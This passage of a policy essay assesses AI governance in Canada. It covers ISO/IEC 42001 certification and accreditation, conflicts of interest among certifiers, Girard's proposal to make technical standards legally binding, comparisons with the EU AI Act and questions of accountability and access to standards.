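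Tests also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's five newest model reports are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, while a certifier may visit only once a year. A certifier could not realistically repeat a full product assessment for every new model, but a management system can require the developer to test each one before release. *AI Certification* (2021) argued for something like this before the standard existed. It noted that no program certified the development process, and suggested that ISO's early work on a management-system standard might fill the gap. An auditor could ask Google who saw the test results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, what they decided and why, none of which a benchmark can show. The public would benefit more if companies had to publish the answers.

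It is still unclear whether certified organizations end up with safer AI. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organizations adopted the standard. These gains mostly benefit the organization, and a company could have all of them without its AI making fewer mistakes. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption "thin", partly because accredited certification only began in 2024 and 2025.

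### Unaccredited certificates and firms that also give advice

ISO does not issue certificates, and a firm can sell one for ISO/IEC 42001 without any accreditation. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns about cheap unaccredited offers. His firm competes with these sellers, but his reasoning is sound because nobody independent has checked an unaccredited certifier. A buyer should find the names of the certifier and its accreditation body, then confirm that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. Google makes this fairly easy by directing readers to IAF CertSearch, a public database of accredited certificates. OpenAI's security page has an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but does not name the certifier.

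Accreditation also limits what else a certifier can sell. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not offer advice on setting up management systems, though it may offer general training. If a related firm has advised a client, the recognized safeguard is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that client's system. According to its *ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells the standard, training, a "pre-certification assessment" and the certificate. The rules allow this if the assessment points out gaps without telling the client how to close them, but a certifier that wants to keep a customer has an incentive to give that advice.

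The large auditing firms that Girard expected to do this work face the same problem, since they also advise companies on AI. KPMG (2026) says its Canadian firm sought its own certificate because firms that advise on responsible AI should apply the same discipline internally. PwC's Canadian firm offers certification to others, according to PwC's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification*. Such firms can keep the two businesses apart by certifying through a separate entity, as EY does with EY CertifyPoint. In its pilot, the SCC also found that accountants' codes of conduct may make it harder for their firms to carry out ISO assessments, which would be an obstacle to Girard's plan to use existing professions. In its report, the SCC asks professional bodies and standards organizations to reconcile the two sets of rules.

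## Why Girard wants some standards to have the force of law

No federal law in Canada requires a company to follow ISO/IEC 42001. Girard sees this as the main limit of voluntary standards. A committee could write a demanding fairness test for the hypothetical hiring tool, but the tool's maker could ignore it.

Canada usually makes a standard binding by incorporating it by reference in a regulation. The regulation can name one edition, or it can name the standard "as amended from time to time", in which case each new edition becomes binding when the standards body publishes it.

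A standard can't become binding this way before the regulation that names it does, and federal regulations are slow to make. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Requirements for developing, managing and reviewing regulations* (2025) lists the steps. A department must show that a problem calls for government intervention and that a regulation is the best tool. It must consult the people affected, estimate costs and benefits, and consider the effects on small businesses and different groups. The draft then appears in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal, normally for 30 days of comment. Technical rules that could significantly affect trade may need at least 70 days.

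Technical details can also become outdated once they are in a regulation. TheFutureEconomy.ca's *How Standards will Modernize Canadian Regulatory Policy* gives the example of Canada's rules on secure electronic signatures. The rules were meant to encourage electronic signatures, but they prescribe technology that is now old and expensive, and now hinder adoption.

According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2024), Girard told MPs on 27 May 2024 that Health Canada keeps an online list of standards that manufacturers can use to show they comply with its medical device regulations. When a new kind of hip replacement arrives, the department can add a standard to the list without changing the regulations. This approach works only where suitable regulations already exist, which is not the case for most uses of AI.

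### A new kind of legal instrument, or an advisory body

Girard's more ambitious proposal, in CIGI's *Canada needs its "New Approach" to streamline digital rulemaking* (2023), is to amend the Statutory Instruments Act, the federal law on how the government makes and publishes regulations. The Act currently treats standards as documents that a regulation may incorporate. Girard wants it to recognize mandatory standards, technical specifications and conformity assessment programs as legal instruments in their own right, alongside regulations.

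Ministers could then ask the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) for a mandatory standard as soon as a new technology reached the market, or even while Parliament was still drafting the relevant law. Under Girard's approach, the law sets out companies' obligations and the penalties for breaching them, and a standard or regulation sets out how they can comply.

In the hiring example, Parliament might forbid automated tools from unfairly rejecting members of particular groups. A minister would request a standard for measuring this, an accredited organization would convene a committee to choose a test, and every maker of such tools would have to use it. Because Girard's proposal also covers conformity assessment programs, the government could require an accredited body to check the results, and the maker could no longer decline to be assessed.

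The proposal had supporters in the Senate. In *Canada Needs a New Approach to Digital Rule Making*, Woo and Deacon (2023) announced that they had invited Girard to brief parliamentarians. Senator Colin Deacon complained that Canada regulates "in decades" while technology changes in months.

Two months after that paper, Girard proposed a milder design in his paper on privacy law. Federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators would form an advisory body, like those that chief inspectors already use for electrical and plumbing safety. The body would tell standards organizations what regulators need, review the resulting standards and oversee the programs for checking compliance. Each regulator would then decide whether to adopt a standard, by having it cited in a regulation or adding it to a list of recognized standards.

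The advisory body would not require new legislation, and it would let privacy commissioners help design standards while remaining independent enough to investigate companies that use them. But it could not force anyone to adopt anything, and the model would be harder to copy for AI because Canada has no AI regulator to lead it. An AI version would have to draw its members from existing regulators of fields such as health, transport, privacy and banking.

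### The European model is less strict than Girard suggests

Girard borrowed the title of his 2023 proposal from the European Union. Until the 1980s, European governments tried to write technical details into product laws and took years to agree on them. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, a law sets only essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve. The European Commission asks the European standards organizations to work out the details. If the Commission accepts the finished text, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

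When a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU's AI Act applies this presumption of conformity to high-risk AI, a category that includes tools for selecting job applicants. For example, the Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, and a harmonised standard is supposed to set out how developers can check this.

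Girard told MPs that once such a standard is published, "Industry has to comply with it," but the EU's regulation on standardization defines a standard as a specification that is not compulsory. A developer may meet the AI Act's requirements another way, but must then prove that its method is good enough. Developers can still face strong pressure to use the standard. For example, developers of certain biometric systems may assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an independent body must do the assessment.

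Girard proposes standards for Canada that companies would have to follow, which is stricter than the European model he cites. If a European standard turns out to be badly designed, a developer with a better method can use that method instead. Under a mandatory Canadian standard, the developer would have to wait for the committee to revise the text, unless the law allowed equivalent methods.

Europe requires less outside assessment than Girard wants. Under the AI Act, the maker of the hiring tool would carry out its own conformity assessment, with no independent body involved. Canada could therefore copy the European procedure for standards closely and still not get the third-party checks his argument depends on.

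Girard also gave the wrong date for the Commission's request for ten AI standards. He said it came in December 2023, but the Commission adopted it on 22 May 2023, and negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December. The requested standards covered subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

Girard also told the committee that Britain can put approved standards on a website and "people know they have to comply". But Britain's designated standards are voluntary too, and its AI Standards Hub provides information and training but can't bind companies. His American example was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose AI risk management framework is voluntary. None of the three places he named makes AI standards compulsory the way he proposes for Canada.

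### Was Girard right about speed?

In the same testimony, Girard said there was "no way" that Canada would have AI regulations before 2028, but that mandatory standards could be in place within a year if the government had the power to request them.

The first half looks right so far for the general federal rules he seems to have had in mind. The government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left much of the detail to later regulations. It died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as Stevenson and da Mota recount in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*.

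The forecast was too broad if taken literally. Since September 2023, Quebec's privacy law has required organizations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants. These rules are narrow, and neither requires anyone to test a hiring tool for fairness.

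AIDA's failure also supports Girard's diagnosis less than it might seem to, because his proposal would speed up the step from a law to its detailed rules, and AIDA never became law. He told the same committee that legislation has to come first, to "establish the broad strokes". Without an AI law, a mandatory standard on hiring tools would have no general legal duty to spell out in detail, unless it could rest on an existing law such as privacy or human rights legislation. A minister could have requested the standard while AIDA was before Parliament, but Canada would then have had a finished standard it couldn't enforce.

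Nobody has tested the one-year claim in Canada because ministers never received the power to make such requests. Girard relies on the experience of the Digital Governance Standards Institute, which he says can develop a standard within a year. Europe offers a harder test, since it had both the power and a formal request, and its experience is discouraging:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the AI standards |
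| April 2025 | The original deadline passes without the full set of standards |
| October 2025 | The first draft written for the request, on quality management, goes out for public comment |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the rules for high-risk AI |

The first draft reached public comment 29 months after the request, and it still needed revision and approval. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. The Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Stevenson and da Mota write that the Act is "fully in force", but even under the original timetable some of its duties would not apply until August 2027.

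Canada would not necessarily be as slow as Europe, where committees have to reconcile the views of many countries and cover ten subjects rather than one. But a standard that gives companies legal protection needs more precision than a voluntary guide, and committees argue about precision. A Canadian committee could probably finish a standard on how to document a hiring tool within a year. If it had to set the lowest acceptable selection rate for a minority group, it might take much longer, or it might meet its deadline by leaving the number out.

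After the standard was published, someone would still have to train assessors and accredit their firms. The standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 came out a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Girard's estimate of one year is best read as the time needed to write the standard, with compulsory assessment following later.

### Who would answer for the standard?

Taylor Bachrach, then a New Democratic MP, raised the most serious objection at the hearing. Standards organizations work at arm's length from government, and he worried about asking an "unaccountable body" to settle contested social questions. His example was a bill on online harms, where people disagree about basic definitions. The hiring tool raises the same problem, since a committee would decide how much inequality between groups the law should allow.

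Girard answered that regulators sit on the committees and vote. If they agree as a group that a draft won't help companies comply with the law, "it's not going to go anywhere". Canada can also take an international standard and change the parts it finds too weak. He assured the MPs that "you have the last word" on the content of any document they adopt.

That is a good defence of incorporation by reference, because the regulator reads the finished standard before deciding whether to use it. It fits less well with Girard's opening statement at the same hearing, which described standards that would have the force of law "once they were developed". Elected officials would not have the last word if a standard became law automatically. Requiring a minister's approval first would give them the last word but slow the process somewhat. A reference to a standard "as amended from time to time" raises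 the same difficulty, since the committee can later change a rule the government has already accepted.

Bachrach said the process sounded "an awful lot" like making regulations. Girard replied that standards committees have the right checks and balances and work faster. But some of the time saved might come from skipping the analysis of costs, benefits and effects on different groups that a department must do for a regulation. An amended Act could require the same analysis for mandatory standards, at least those that involve value judgments. It could also require a minister to approve every new edition.

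Girard's amendment might improve parliamentary oversight in one respect. The Statutory Instruments Act refers statutory instruments to a parliamentary committee for scrutiny, so a standard with that status could come before the committee directly. National Farmers Union's *Annual Regulatory Modernization Bill Consultation* calls the committee's role essential. But the committee checks whether an instrument stays within the authority that Parliament delegated. It could object that a fairness standard went beyond the law, but it would not normally decide whether the standard's threshold was fair.

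#### Industry influence

Bachrach also asked about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Unions had complained to MPs that officials consulted them on rules that were already essentially written. Girard said the remedy was openness and the rules on balanced committees. When another MP, Jenica Atwin, asked whether incorporation by reference was undemocratic, he replied that there was "no regulatory capture or industry capture". He based this on his nine years at the SCC and cited no study of who shapes the standards.

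Girard was more realistic in 2020, when he warned that standards reflect the views of those who invest the time. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing Europe's AI standards came from companies and consultancies. Membership alone doesn't prove that they got their way. Canada's voting rules would at least prevent industry from approving a standard alone, and funding would help weaker groups use their seats. The EU already funds organizations that represent consumers and workers in standards work, and Canada could attach similar funding to every request for a mandatory standard.

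The SCC's dual role would also need attention. Deacon, who supports Girard's amendment, argues in *A fix for Canada's growing red tape problem* that the SCC has a conflict of interest because it oversees standards development and also sells accreditation. According to Girard's privacy paper, the SCC earned $10.4 million in 2021 and received about $19.3 million from the federal government. Compulsory assessment would bring it more customers. Deacon would remove accreditation from the SCC, a larger reform than the change to the Act that Girard presented to MPs.

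#### Laws behind a paywall

Standards organizations often sell their documents to pay for their work. If a standard becomes law, people may have to buy a copy to find out what the law requires. The Treasury Board requires incorporated documents to be accessible, which doesn't necessarily mean free. In 2018, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal upheld the Canadian Standards Association's copyright in the Canadian Electrical Code, even though governments had adopted the Code as law.

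In March 2024, by contrast, the EU's highest court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four harmonised standards on toy safety that two non-profit groups had requested, because such standards form part of EU law. Girard notes that Canadian standards organizations are exploring ways to make mandatory standards easier for the public to obtain. The simplest solution would be for the government to pay for free publication of any standard it makes compulsory. Job applicants could then read the test that a hiring tool had to pass, and researchers could criticize the test.

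### The law in 2026

Parliament has not adopted Girard's amendment. The federal government's consolidated text of the *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985), current to 17 June 2026, shows that the Act was last amended on 18 June 2015, to confirm that regulations could incorporate documents written by outside bodies. Deacon was still calling for reform in December 2025. The short-term plans in Justice Canada's *Reducing Red Tape* are much more modest and concern publication in the Canada Gazette and obsolete text.

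The federal government launched its "AI for All" strategy in June 2026. Stevenson and da Mota report that privacy and online safety laws are a major pillar of it. A strategy does not oblige companies to meet a standard or hire an assessor, so they can ignore AI standards unless a law or contract requires compliance.

Stevenson and da Mota doubt that Canada should write a comprehensive AI rulebook. More than 98 percent of its technology firms are small or very small, and many must already satisfy foreign rules. They would prefer that Canada persuade other countries to accept one another's assessments and keep domestic rules for areas that need them, such as online harms and French-language obligations. Girard partly shares this concern. He told MPs that misaligned rules within Canada can force a company to certify a product up to five times for a small market. His proposal would be compatible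 with theirs if most mandatory standards were international, but every Canadian deviation from them would add to the cost.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first American state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Girard would start with a standard and build compulsory assessment on it, while Illinois took the more direct route of putting the audit duty in the statute. The law guarantees demand for auditors, which voluntary assurance has struggled to create, but it covers only a few large companies and would not reach the maker of an ordinary hiring tool.
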